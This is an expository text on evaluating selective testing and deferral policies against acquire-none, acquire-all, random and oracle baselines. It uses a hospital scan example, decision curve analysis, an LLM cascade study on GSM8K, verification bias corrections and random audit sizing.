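Take 1,000 people who have had the blood test, with the same drug and scan as before. Treating an ill person gains 1 unit (worth $20,000), treating a healthy one loses 0.25, and the scan has a sensitivity and specificity of 95 percent. The blood test sorts these people into five groups:

| People | Probability of illness | Best act without a scan | Value of scanning the whole group, before the price |
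|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 percent | do not treat | 2.7 |
| 250 | 10 percent | do not treat | 20.9 |
| 150 | 20 percent | either | 27.0 |
| 100 | 50 percent | treat | 9.4 |
| 100 | 90 percent | treat | 0 |

Under acquire-none, the doctor treats the 200 people at 50 and 90 percent, which gains 125 units over treating nobody. Scanning everyone adds another 60.0 units before subtracting the cost of the scans. The next table shows each policy's gain over acquire-none after subtracting the cost of its scans. The selective policy scans the people inside the testing interval, and random deferral scans the same number of people, chosen at random.

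| Price of a scan | People scanned by the selective policy | Acquire-all | Random deferral | Selective policy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ($400) | 500 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 47.3 | 69.6 |
| 0.05 ($1,000) | 500 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 32.3 | 66.4 |
| 0.06 ($1,200) | 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 65.3 |
| 0.10 ($2,000) | 150 | −40.0 | −6.0 | 12.0 | 61.0 |

At a price of 0.02, a hospital that scans everyone gets most of the benefit, and selection adds 7.3 units. Selection adds the most at 0.06, where scanning everyone and scanning no one are equally good. The gain there is 27.3 units, or about $546,000 for the cohort. Below 0.06, the better baseline is scanning everyone, which requires twice as many scans as the selective policy, so the selective policy's lead grows as the price rises. Above 0.06, the better baseline is scanning no one, which has no scan costs, so the lead shrinks as the price rises.

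The oracle scans about 107 people. These are the ill people who would otherwise go untreated and whom the scan would detect, and the healthy people in the 50 percent group whom it would clear. At a price of 0.10, the oracle gains 61 units and the selective policy gains 12. A different cut-off cannot close this gap, because the selective policy already makes the best use of the five probabilities. Closing it would require a signal that distinguishes ill people from healthy people within a group.

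If the hospital must use exactly 150 scans at a price of 0.10, choosing people by the value of a scan picks the group at 20 percent and gains 12.0 units. Choosing the most uncertain diagnoses picks the 100 people at 50 percent and 50 of those at 20 percent, and gains 3.4. Choosing at random loses 6.0. The uncertainty rule beats both random deferral and acquire-none, so it would look successful in a study with only those two baselines. But it spends two thirds of its scans on people for whom a scan is worth 0.094, less than its price. Comparing the policy with another plausible ranking reveals this and needs no new data.

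### Decision curves and their "treat all" and "treat none" lines

Medical researchers often compare a test with two lines labeled "treat all" and "treat none", which are easy to confuse with acquire-all and acquire-none. "Treat all" means giving everyone the drug without looking at any test, and "treat none" means giving it to nobody.

In the cohort, treating all 1,000 people is worth only 3.75 units, because 203 of them are ill and the harm to the other 797 nearly cancels the benefit. At a price of 0.10, scanning everyone and treating according to the results is worth 85 units after subtracting the price of the scans. Using the blood test alone is worth 125 units, 40 more than scanning everyone. A study that compared scanning everyone only with treating everybody or nobody would miss this difference and strongly recommend the scans.

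The lines come from decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted a measure that reflects the consequences of decisions but needs only the data on which researchers test a model. It is called net benefit, and for n patients and an action threshold of p it is:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

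The factor p / (1 − p) is the harm of treating a healthy person as a fraction of the benefit of treating an ill one. At a threshold of 20 percent it is 0.25, so dividing the cohort's units by 1,000 gives net benefit. Never requesting the costlier test (acquire-none) has a net benefit of 0.125.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, work through an example with 100 men who might need a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have an aggressive cancer. A new blood marker is positive for 72 men, including 22 of the 25. A urologist who would do up to 10 biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10 percent, which makes a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit per 100 men is 25 − 75/9, or 16.7, if every man has a biopsy, and 22 − 50/9, or 16.4, if only men with a positive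 marker do. So this urologist should biopsy every man and ignore the marker. At a threshold of 20 percent the figures are 6.25 and 9.5, so the marker is worth using. The two policies tie at about 11 percent.

A decision curve plots a line for each policy, showing its net benefit over a range of thresholds. The policy with the highest line at a given threshold is the best for people who hold that threshold, so doctors who disagree about the harms can use the same graph. In the example, the thresholds run from 5 to 20 percent. About 4 percent of biopsies cause an infection, which is a reason not to biopsy patients whose risk is below 5 percent, and few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20 percent.

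#### Subtracting the harm of the test

The formula does not account for the harm of testing. To include it, researchers estimate it as in the urologist's ultrasound example above and subtract it from the net benefit at every threshold. If a doctor would do at most 30 magnetic resonance scans to find one cancer, the harm is 1/30, or 0.033, per scan. If the marker in the example required such a scan, its net benefit at a threshold of 20 percent would fall from 9.5 to about 6.2 per 100 men, and it would no longer be better than a biopsy for everyone.

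A selective policy should lose this amount only for the people it tests. The *dca tutorial*, a software guide from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, uses data on 750 patients, 335 of them at intermediate risk. Measuring a marker only in those 335, at a harm of 0.033 each, would lose 0.015 of net benefit, compared with 0.033 for measuring it in everyone. In the cohort, at a price of 0.10, the deduction is 0.10 for acquire-all and 0.015 for the selective policy. A decision curve with these deductions and a line for acquire-none makes the same comparison as the cohort table, but for many thresholds.

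#### Misreadings of the curve

Doctors have to choose a treatment threshold before looking at the decision curve, by weighing the harm of unnecessary treatment against the harm of missed treatment. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a common mistake in which researchers find that a model does best at thresholds between 30 and 40 percent and then advise treatment above that risk.

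It is also a mistake to average a curve's height over thresholds and call the result a score. Net benefit gives a true positive a value of 1 at every threshold, though what that unit is worth changes with the threshold. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compare it with Brier loss, a measure from computer science that holds the sum of the two error costs fixed instead. The formulas are related by:

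Brier loss = 2 × (1 − p) × (share of people who are ill − net benefit)

At any one threshold, net benefit and Brier loss rank models in the same order. But a 0.01 lead in net benefit corresponds to a 0.018 lead in Brier loss at a threshold of 10 percent and a 0.010 lead at 50 percent, so the two measures can rank models differently when averaged over thresholds. Millard and colleagues conclude that such averages need weights chosen for the particular clinical use.

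#### When the treatment is itself a test

When a decision curve evaluates whether to order the costlier test, its "treat all" and "treat none" baselines are the same as always and never requesting that test. In *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, for example, "treat all" means sending every patient straight to invasive angiography.

*Evaluation of selective bone scan staging in prostate cancer* uses such curves to compare rules for choosing which men should have a bone scan. The best rule depends on how many scans a doctor would do to find one positive result. Scanning everyone was best for doctors willing to do 40 to 100 scans. Following the European Association of Urology guideline was best at 33 to 40, and scanning only the men that association classes as high-risk was best at 14 to 32. At 10 to 13, the best rule was to scan only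 one group from another risk classification. These curves count every positive scan as a benefit, even if it would not change the man's treatment, so they may favor scanning men whose treatment is already settled.

*Novel decision-theoretic and risk-stratification metrics of predictive performance* (Katki, 2018) applies the random baseline to genetic testing for BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, which cause high risks of breast and ovarian cancer. The cheaper test is a model that uses each woman's family history to estimate her chance of carrying a mutation. Katki's measure, the net benefit of information, is the gain from using the model to choose women for testing over choosing the same number at random.

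The data covered 4,589 Ashkenazi Jewish volunteers, 102 of whom carried a mutation. A cut-off of 0.78 percent would send 44 percent of the volunteers for testing and find 80 percent of the carriers, while testing the same number at random would find about 44 percent. The 10 percent cut-off in British and American guidance would send only 4.5 percent for testing and find about 29 percent of the carriers. By Katki's measure, the model does best at cut-offs between 0.78 and 5 percent.

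Comparing the policy with random requests does not settle which cut-off to use, because it leaves out the price of the test. Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 0.78 percent takes about 35 extra tests for each extra carrier found. At the $500 to $1,000 per test that Katki cites, finding one more carrier would cost $17,500 to $35,000. Deciding whether that is worth paying requires comparing the policy with never requesting the test.

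Katki also shows that a high AUROC can mean little when a condition is rare. A perfect test for a condition that affects 1 person in 1,000 improves on random selection no more than a test with an AUROC of 0.55 does for a condition that affects 1 in 100.

### A signal that measured only difficulty

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested a deferral signal called semantic entropy against all four baselines. Their system asks the small model the same question ten times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The entropy is zero if all the answers agree and highest if they all differ. They used 250 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection, with Google's Gemma-3 1B as the small model and Gemma-3 12B as the larger one.

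The small model solved 37.2 percent of the problems and the larger one 48.4 percent. When the system deferred the 56 percent of problems with the highest entropy, it solved 52.8 percent, 9.3 points more than random deferral at the same rate and 4.4 more than the larger model alone. Based on the published rates, the larger model would correct 50 of the small model's wrong answers and replace 22 of its right answers with wrong ones. The 141 deferred problems included 45 of the 50 corrections and only 6 of the 22 new errors.

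On an earlier set of 96 artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors about as well as a simple count of digits and operations. Semantic entropy, which required ten answers per question, had an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another, close to its 0.87 on GSM8K. Ranking the problems by the count gave AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83. The difficulty of these problems depends on how many digits and operations they contain, which a simple program can count from the text without calling any model.

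Pishehvar and colleagues call this comparison a difficulty baseline, and to their knowledge no earlier study of cascades reports one. On GSM8K they measured difficulty by the number of calculation steps in the official solution, which gave an AUROC of 0.65. A working system could not use this ranking, because it would need the solution first. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.22 higher, which is good evidence that entropy reflects something about how well the small model handles each problem, beyond the number of steps the problem takes.

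A plain ranking by difficulty can be too weak a control when the goal is to predict rescues. Both models solve the easy problems and fail the hardest, so rescues are most common at middle difficulty. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore also scored each problem by how often the larger model rescued other problems of similar difficulty. This score can capture that peak, but it is noisy when there are few problems at each difficulty level. They recommend calculating both controls and requiring a signal to beat the better one.

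#### Headroom

On the arithmetic problems, an oracle with a perfect signal would have solved 67.7 percent, compared with 65.6 percent for the larger model alone, so no policy could have gained more than 2.1 points over acquire-all. On GSM8K the maximum gain was 8.8 points.

Headroom is the accuracy an oracle gains over acquire-all, the policy of always using the larger model. The oracle defers only the questions that the small model gets wrong and the larger one gets right, so it misses only those that both get wrong. Acquire-all also misses the questions that only the small model gets right, and headroom equals their share of all questions. It was 5.3 points for the two Qwen models that Wang and colleagues ran. Headroom does not depend on the accuracy gap between the models, which was 27 points on the arithmetic problems.

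Developers can estimate headroom by running both models on a small sample before they build a signal. Pishehvar and colleagues did this for PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Both models failed 72 percent of the sample, and the small model never succeeded where the larger one failed. They dropped the benchmark because answering these questions requires looking up the facts.

Headroom limits only how much accuracy a cascade can gain over acquire-all. Even with no headroom, a firm can still cut costs if the cascade sends easy questions to the small model without losing accuracy.

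#### The cost of the signal

The GSM8K cascade was more accurate than the larger model alone, but it also cost more if cost is proportional to model size. The cascade takes ten answers from the small model for each question and defers 56 percent of questions. By the cost requirement described earlier, it saves money only if one answer from the larger model costs more than about 23 answers from the small one. Gemma-3 12B has about 12 times as many parameters as the 1B model. At that ratio, the cascade cost as much per question as 16.7 answers from the small model, compared with 12 for sending every question to the larger model.

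Pishehvar and colleagues then tried fewer answers from the small model. With five, the AUROC stayed at 0.87 and the cascade solved 52.0 percent of problems at a cost of 11.6, slightly better than the larger model on both counts. With three, the AUROC fell to 0.79. The number of answers also changes the acquire-none baseline, which uses the small model's most common answer. That answer was right on 31 percent of problems when chosen from three answers and 39 percent when chosen from ten.

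They also tried to avoid the repeated answers altogether. They ran both models on 150 problems, stored the outcomes, and predicted the outcome of each new problem from those of the most similar stored problems. This cut the cost per question to 6.8. On the arithmetic problems, the method predicted the larger model's success with an AUROC of 0.91. Before trying it on GSM8K, they measured the correlation between a problem's difficulty and that of its neighbors. On the arithmetic set it was 0.98, so the method was only looking up difficulty. On GSM8K it was 0.23, and the AUROC for the larger model's success fell to 0.52, about as good as guessing.

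On GSM8K, the stored outcomes predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.87 for entropy. With such a weak signal, deferring 56 percent of problems would probably solve fewer problems than using the larger model for all of them, so the lower cost would come with lower accuracy.

#### How far the positive result goes

The evidence for semantic entropy comes from one kind of problem and one pair of models. Semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with nearly the same AUROC on a second sample of 150 GSM8K problems. But the accuracy figures come from a curve that Pishehvar and colleagues drew using the same 250 problems, and the 9.3-point lead is the largest on that curve.

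The larger model's 48.4 percent is also low for grade-school problems. The experiments limited each answer to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have cut off some of its longer solutions. If so, the larger model would do better in normal use, and the cascade's lead over it would shrink.

### Risk–coverage and cost–quality curves

Researchers draw two kinds of curve for policies like these. A risk–coverage curve describes only the cases that the cheaper test decides. Coverage is their share of all cases, and risk is the error rate among them. A cost–quality curve describes the whole system, plotting its accuracy or net benefit against its total cost. The GSM8K results give both:

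| Deferral rate | Coverage | Error rate on problems the small model keeps | Accuracy of the whole cascade | Accuracy of random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 63 percent | 37.2 percent | 37.2 percent |
| 17 percent | 83 percent | 57 percent | 42.4 percent | 39.1 percent |
| 37 percent | 63 percent | 46 percent | 50.0 percent | 41.3 percent |
| 56 percent | 44 percent | 32 percent | 52.8 percent | 43.5 percent |
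| 77 percent | 23 percent | 7 percent | 51.6 percent | 46.0 percent |
| 100 percent | 0 | – | 48.4 percent | 48.4 percent |

The error rate on the kept problems falls all the way down the table, but the accuracy of the whole cascade peaks at 56 percent deferral and then declines, because the system starts to defer problems that the small model had solved and the larger one gets wrong. A risk–coverage curve cannot show this decline because it contains no information about the larger model. That curve suits systems that abstain, or a firm that has promised a certain error rate on its small model's answers. A firm deciding whether deferral is worthwhile needs the cost–quality curve.

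A cost–quality curve can be read vertically, for the extra quality at a given cost, or horizontally, for the saving at a given quality. The horizontal reading suits a firm already satisfied with its larger model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses a small classifier to predict whether a model will succeed, based on the model's internal activity before it answers. At one cut-off, a cascade built on this classifier matched the larger model's accuracy of 91.2 percent at 17 percent lower cost.

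### What to report

#### The whole curve, with the baselines on it

A developer who tries enough cut-offs can usually find one at which the policy looks good. On GSM8K, for example, the policy's lead over random deferral was 3.3 points at a deferral rate of 17 percent, 9.3 at 56 percent and 2.3 at 89 percent. A graph that shows the policy at every cost, along with acquire-none, acquire-all, random deferral and the oracle, lets readers judge the policy at their own budget. If there are several models to choose from, the graph should also include each model on its own, as in Bouchard's comparison.

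#### The cost of the cheaper test

The reported cost should include everything the system spends before it decides whether to defer. In Kotte's study, leaving out the small model's cost on deferred queries raised the reported saving from about 13 percent to 31 percent. Leaving out that cost also hides another baseline, which is to skip the cheaper test and go straight to the costlier one.

In the cohort, scanning everyone is worth 182.9 units without the blood test and 185.0 with it, before subtracting the price of the scans. The blood test adds only 2.1 units, or about $42 per person, when everyone is scanned anyway. With scans priced at 0.02, the selective policy is worth 9.4 units more than scanning everyone without a blood test, or about $188 per person. If the blood test costs more than this, the hospital should drop it and scan everyone.

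#### A cut-off chosen on other data

Developers should choose the cut-off on one set of cases and measure the policy on another. If the signal comes from a fitted model, that model should also be fitted without the test data. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, give the example of a model that predicts an outcome in 500 patients from 20 columns of random numbers. If 10 percent of the patients have the outcome, the model will typically reach an AUROC of about 0.70 on the data used to build it, although it can do no better than 0.50 on new patients.

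When data are scarce, one recommended correction is to divide the cases into ten parts, predict each part with a model built on the other nine, and repeat this for many random divisions. In one simulation with 77 patients and a threshold of 25 percent, the net benefit averaged 0.130 before correction and 0.110 after. The best estimate, from all 740 patients, was 0.117, so the correction went slightly too far but brought the figure closer to that estimate.

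*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applies a similar method to cascades of automatic graders, using each half of the data to choose the settings for the other half. The cascades did worse than the best single grader on seven of nine sets of grading decisions. On a set of essays called ELLIPSE, the best cascade only matched the larger model, and it deferred 98.5 percent of decisions to that model, which is nearly the same as always requesting it but with an extra step.

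#### Intervals for the difference between policies

A confidence interval should describe the difference between the policy and a baseline on the same cases. On GSM8K, the cascade solved 132 problems and the larger model 121. Sixteen problems were solved only by the cascade and 5 only by the larger model. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 8 percentage points, but it does not account for the fact that the cut-off was picked as the best one.

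Small samples can mislead. In a pilot with 15 arithmetic problems, the small model's stated confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.86, but with 96 problems the AUROC was 0.43. Pishehvar and colleagues also found that measuring semantic entropy again on the same 96 problems changed its AUROC by 0.04, so they treat smaller differences as noise.

Some decision theorists see little use for intervals. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues compare two bus routes that take 30 and 35 minutes on average, and argue that a person in a hurry should take the faster one even if the difference is not statistically significant. This works when switching costs nothing and the traveler has to choose now. But Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, note that a hospital that replaces an established practice too early may incur costs it cannot recover.

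They calculate the probability that a model has a higher net benefit than both treating everyone and treating no one, and the probability that it is the best of all the available options. The same calculation would suit a deferral policy, with acquire-none and acquire-all as the comparisons. A hospital that already scans everyone might want a high probability that the policy is better before it stops scanning half its patients, while one choosing its first policy can go with the option that has the highest estimated net benefit.

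#### Results for subgroups

A policy can beat every baseline on average and still fail an identifiable group of people. Suppose that 100 of the 400 people in the cohort at 2 percent belong to a group in whom the blood test reads too low. Their real probability of illness is 8 percent, and it is zero for the other 300. The stated 2 percent is still correct on average, so a calibration check across the whole cohort would not detect the error. When a scan costs 0.02, the selective policy still gains 47.3 units, but it scans none of the 100. A scan would be worth 0.0645 to each of them, more than three times its cost, so they would be better off under acquire-all.

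Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, describe how a prediction model can leave a group worse off than it would have been without the model. To detect this harm in a deferral policy, researchers have to compare the policy with the baselines separately in each group. They need enough cases in each group with known outcomes and results from the costlier test.

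## Judging the policy when only deferred cases have the costlier result

The comparisons in the previous section need cases with results from both tests, but a hospital that adopts a selective policy gets both results only for the patients it scans. With scans priced at 0.02 units, the policy for the cohort of 1,000 scans the 500 people with a 10, 20 or 50 percent probability of illness. It sends home the 400 people at 2 percent and treats the 100 at 90 percent without scanning them. On average, 8 of those sent home are ill and 10 of those treated are healthy, but without scans the hospital can't tell which ones. Some of the ill will come back when they get worse, though perhaps to another hospital, while a healthy person who takes the drug and stays well looks the same as someone the drug cured.

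Records from before the policy have a similar gap, because doctors chose whom to scan.

### How checking only some people distorts accuracy

Verification bias arises when researchers measure a test's accuracy only on people who also had a better test, and the first test's result influenced who got the better one. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, and a screening test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. Everyone who tests positive gets a definitive test, but only one in ten of those who test negative does.

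| | Screening positive, all checked | Screening negative | Screening negative and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 81 |

Of the 82 ill people with a definitive result, 80 tested positive on the screening test, so its sensitivity appears to be 98 percent. Its specificity appears to be 47 percent (81 of 171). The test seems to miss almost nobody because the researchers got definitive results for few of the people who tested negative.

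The share of ill people within each screening result is still correct, because only that result affected who got the definitive test. Begg and Greenes used this in 1983 to correct the bias. Of the 83 people with negative results who got the definitive test, 2 were ill, so about 20 of all 830 people with negative results were ill. The corrected sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80 percent.

Alonzo applies this correction to 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under strain. Only 78 also had invasive angiography to check for coronary artery disease. Doctors ordered it for 62.5 percent of patients with a positive echocardiogram and 6.9 percent of those with a negative one. The correction lowers the echocardiogram's sensitivity from 74.1 to 24.0 percent and raises its specificity from 65.0 to 94.4 percent. The effect was smaller in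 *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, where sensitivity fell from 97 to 86 percent.

The corrected sensitivity of 24 percent may be too low. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the correction assumes only the echocardiogram result decides who gets angiography. Of the 407 patients with a negative echocardiogram, 28 had angiography, and 15 of those had the disease. Doctors probably chose the patients who worried them most, in which case the other 379 were less likely to have the disease. With no assumptions about the patients who didn't have angiography, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 10 to 83 percent.

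Machine-learning researchers call the wider problem selective labels, meaning that past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) mention diagnosing patients and predicting reoffending from data on defendants released before trial. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a judge may use information that nobody recorded. Detained defendants may then differ from released ones in ways missing from the data.

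### Filling the gaps in old records

Take the 400 people at 2 percent, and suppose again that 100 of them belong to a group in whom the blood test reads too low. Eight of these 100 are ill, and the other 300 people are healthy. Before the hospital had a policy, doctors scanned 50 people from the group and 50 of the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the scan is never wrong. The doctors then found 4 ill people in 100 scans, which suggests a rate of 4 percent, twice the true one. There are three common corrections:

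- Weighting counts each scanned person as several similar people. Doctors scanned half of the group and a sixth of the others, so each scanned member counts as two people and each of the others as six. The 4 ill members count as 8, and 8 of 400 is 2 percent.
- Imputation predicts the missing results. Since 8 percent of the scanned members were ill, it predicts 4 more ill people among the 50 unscanned members and none among the 250 others, for a total of 8.
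- A doubly robust estimate starts with a prediction for everyone, then adds the weighted prediction errors from the people with scans. It is correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

To see why, suppose the prediction model ignores the group and gives everyone a 4 percent probability, or 16 ill people in total. Among the 50 scanned members, it predicts 2 ill people but there are 4. This error of 2 counts double, so it adds 4. Among the 50 scanned non-members, it predicts 2 but there are none. This error counts six times, so it subtracts 12. The total is 16 + 4 − 12 = 8. If the weights are wrong but the model correctly predicts 8 percent for members and zero for non-members, the errors cancel within each group and the total is again 8. Alonzo recommends this method.

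All three corrections assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the chance of illness. If nobody recorded who belonged to the group, they all give 4 percent. They also require that every kind of person had some chance of a scan. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) explains that reweighting cannot recover the value of a measurement the old protocol never took. Estimating that value requires an assumption about how it relates to the measurements that were taken. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes imputation of this kind, in which a model trained on applicants with known outcomes predicts outcomes for the rest.

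A policy with fixed cut-offs breaks the second requirement because it never scans anyone at 2 percent. Weighting its records therefore cannot show how many of those people are ill.

### Judging a new policy from old records

A hospital may want to use old records to judge a policy that orders several tests in turn, but the policy will sometimes request a test that the patient did not have. Von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, study how to estimate what such a policy would spend on tests and lose through wrong diagnoses.

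The right method depends on whether two assumptions hold: that testing does not change the patient's condition, and that the records contain the doctors' reasons for testing. If only the first fails, researchers can reweight whole sequences of past decisions. If only the second fails, they can sometimes reconstruct the missing results and then run the policy on the completed records. If both fail, they cannot determine from the records what the policy would cost.

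Von Kleist and colleagues propose a method for settings where both assumptions hold. It runs the new policy on each old record, refuses any request for a test that the record lacks, and weights the results to correct for the refusals. Some earlier studies refused requests without making this correction. The method also uses more of the data than the usual missing-data weighting. If a policy needs only two of four possible tests, the method uses every record that has those two, while the usual weighting uses only records with all four.

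They tested the methods on artificial data for which they knew the right answer:

| Condition in the data | Result |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | Weighted and doubly robust estimates were close to the truth. Using only complete records, filling gaps with averages, and refusing requests without correction gave wrong answers. |
| Only 0.007 percent of records are complete | No method could judge a policy that orders every test. The new method was less affected for policies that order fewer. |
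| Every patient had all the tests at one stage | Reweighting past sequences failed for policies that sometimes skip those tests. The other weighting methods worked. |
| The records lack some reasons for testing | The weighted estimates stayed fairly close to the truth. |
| Testing changes the patient's condition | Only reweighting past sequences came close. |

The fourth result is reassuring, but von Kleist and colleagues warn that unrecorded reasons may be a bigger problem in practice. A companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023), tests the approach on two real datasets, Heloc and Income. The researchers deleted some values by a rule of their own, and their estimates closely matched the result on the full records. However, their model for the weights had the same form as the deletion rule, whereas a hospital does not know what rule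 its doctors followed.

#### Tabular foundation models

*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi, 2026) applies a newer tool, tabular foundation models, to the same task. These models are trained in advance on many tables and, given some rows of a new table, can predict a missing entry without further training. The paper uses them to estimate how much a policy's tests reduce uncertainty about the answer, minus the price of the tests.

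A rarely used test looks less informative than it is. Suppose only a few records include a spinal-fluid test for Alzheimer's disease, and those records are equally consistent with a high reading meaning a 50 percent or a 90 percent chance of disease. The model reports the average, 70 percent, which corresponds to 0.88 bits of uncertainty, but the uncertainties of the two possibilities average only 0.73 bits. The extra 0.15 bits comes from having few records and would disappear with more, so a fair estimate of the test's value should leave it out. Kobayashi and colleagues do this by drawing many plausible probabilities from the model and averaging their uncertainties.

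On three families of artificial data, the correction reduced the error in the estimated value of a policy, but it raised the share of pairs of policies ranked in the right order by at most about 2 percentage points. The correction was also tested on eight public tables, with 10 to 40 percent of the values deleted at random, and on intensive-care records for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In the sepsis study, policies' values were estimated from 500 to 1,500 records and compared with a reference based on 10,000. The correction again reduced the error, but it did not significantly improve the ranking of policies on either the tables or the sepsis records. On two of the eight tables, the rankings were right less than half the time.

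A hospital choosing between two policies needs to know which is better, so this evidence gives little reason to adopt the method yet. The reference values on real data also came from a tabular model, and the sepsis analysis assumed that only patients' demographics and vital signs affected which laboratory tests they had.

#### Records with every result

These corrections are unnecessary if every case has every result. Researchers can then hide the results, reveal only those a policy requests, and score its decisions, as Baghi did with heart recordings that already contained every lead. They must still assume that testing does not change the patient and that future cases will resemble the recorded ones.

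A hospital can create such records by scanning everyone for a while before it starts to select. For the cohort, this would cost 7.3 units, or about $146,000, more than starting the selective policy at once. But the records become less useful as patients and tests change.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the hospital sends a small random share of the kept cases to the costlier test. Because the hospital sets the probability of an audit, unrecorded reasons don't affect who is scanned, and every patient has some chance of a scan. If it audits one kept patient in 20, each audited patient counts as 20 in the weighted estimate. The hospital should ask for consent, since an audit exposes patients to radiation mainly for the sake of others, but refusals can let unrecorded reasons once again affect who is scanned.

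Small audits give unstable results. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes 500 people who had a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy and 50 of them had cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 had a biopsy and 5 of them had cancer. The scan's sensitivity is 91 percent among people with biopsies and 57 percent after correction. If 2 of those 40 had cancer instead of 5, the corrected figure would be 77 percent, and if none did, it would be 100 percent. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which 10 percent had the definitive test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates mostly ranged from 0.58 to 0.86.

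#### How many cases to audit

If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n audits is (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when e is about 3/n, so a hospital that finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. In planning *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, researchers calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

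For people whom the blood test puts at 2 percent, the rate that matters is the test threshold of 3.4 percent, above which a scan is worth its price. The number of audits needed to show that the rate is below this depends on how many ill people they find:

| Ill people found | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 140 |
| 2 | 190 |
| 5 | 310 |
| 10 | 500 |

If the true rate is 2 percent, there is only about a 16 percent chance that 90 audits will find nobody ill. The hospital should therefore plan for around 500 audits, which would find 10 ill people on average.

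These numbers assume that the hospital learns for certain who is ill. With a specificity of 95 percent, the scan flags 5 in 100 healthy people, so about 7 percent of audits will be positive when 2 percent of people are ill, and about 12 percent when 8 percent are. The hospital can confirm the positive results with a biopsy. It can also estimate the true rate by subtracting 5 points from the share of positive scans and dividing by 0.9, though this is less precise. A firm that audits a small language model by sending some of its kept questions to a larger one has a similar problem, because the audit shows only where the models disagree, and a person has to check which one was right.

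#### What an audit is worth

The hospital can compare an audit's value with its price. A scan costs $400 and is worth about $135 to a person at 2 percent, so the net cost is about $265 per audit, or $26,500 for 100 audits.

If there is an overlooked group like the 100 people at 8 percent, scanning it would gain the hospital about $89,000 for every 1,000 patients who have the blood test, or $890,000 for the next 10,000. The 100 audits are therefore worth buying if there is more than a 3 percent chance that such a group exists and the audits reveal it. A clinic that expects only 1,000 more patients would need a 30 percent chance.

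One round of audits may not be enough. The 100 audits would include about 25 members of the group and find 2 ill people on average, which would justify only auditing more members. If the hospital would keep the same rule whatever it found, the audits would benefit only the people scanned.

### Changes to look for

The hospital can detect some changes without an audit. Suppose the odds of illness double, so that 338 in 1,000 people are ill instead of 203. A patient whose probability of illness the hospital estimates at 2 percent now has a 3.9 percent probability and should have a scan. The share of positive scans among deferred patients will rise from 24 to about 36 percent. The hospital can then double its estimated odds of illness for every patient and apply the same cut-offs, as long as the blood test still separates ill people from healthy ones equally well.

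Drift in the cheaper test can be harder to notice. Suppose a new batch of chemicals makes the blood test read too low, so that the 250 people with a 10 percent risk appear to have a 2 percent risk. The hospital orders half as many scans and saves $100,000 per 1,000 patients, and the remaining scans come back positive as often as expected. But 5.1 percent of the 650 people sent home are now ill, and the net loss is about $318,000. The sudden drop in the deferral rate is a warning, though managers might welcome it as a saving.

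If the hospital investigates whenever 100 audits find at least 5 ill people, it will catch this drift about 58 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With 200 audits and a threshold of 8, the chance of catching it rises to about 80 percent, and the chance of a false alarm stays about the same.

Audits should also cover groups that the policy may defer too rarely. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies within subgroups. If 300 audits find no errors, the overall error rate is probably below 1 percent. But if only 30 of those 300 people are over 80, the error rate in that age group could be as high as 10 percent. The hospital can audit more people from small groups and give each of them less weight in the overall estimate.

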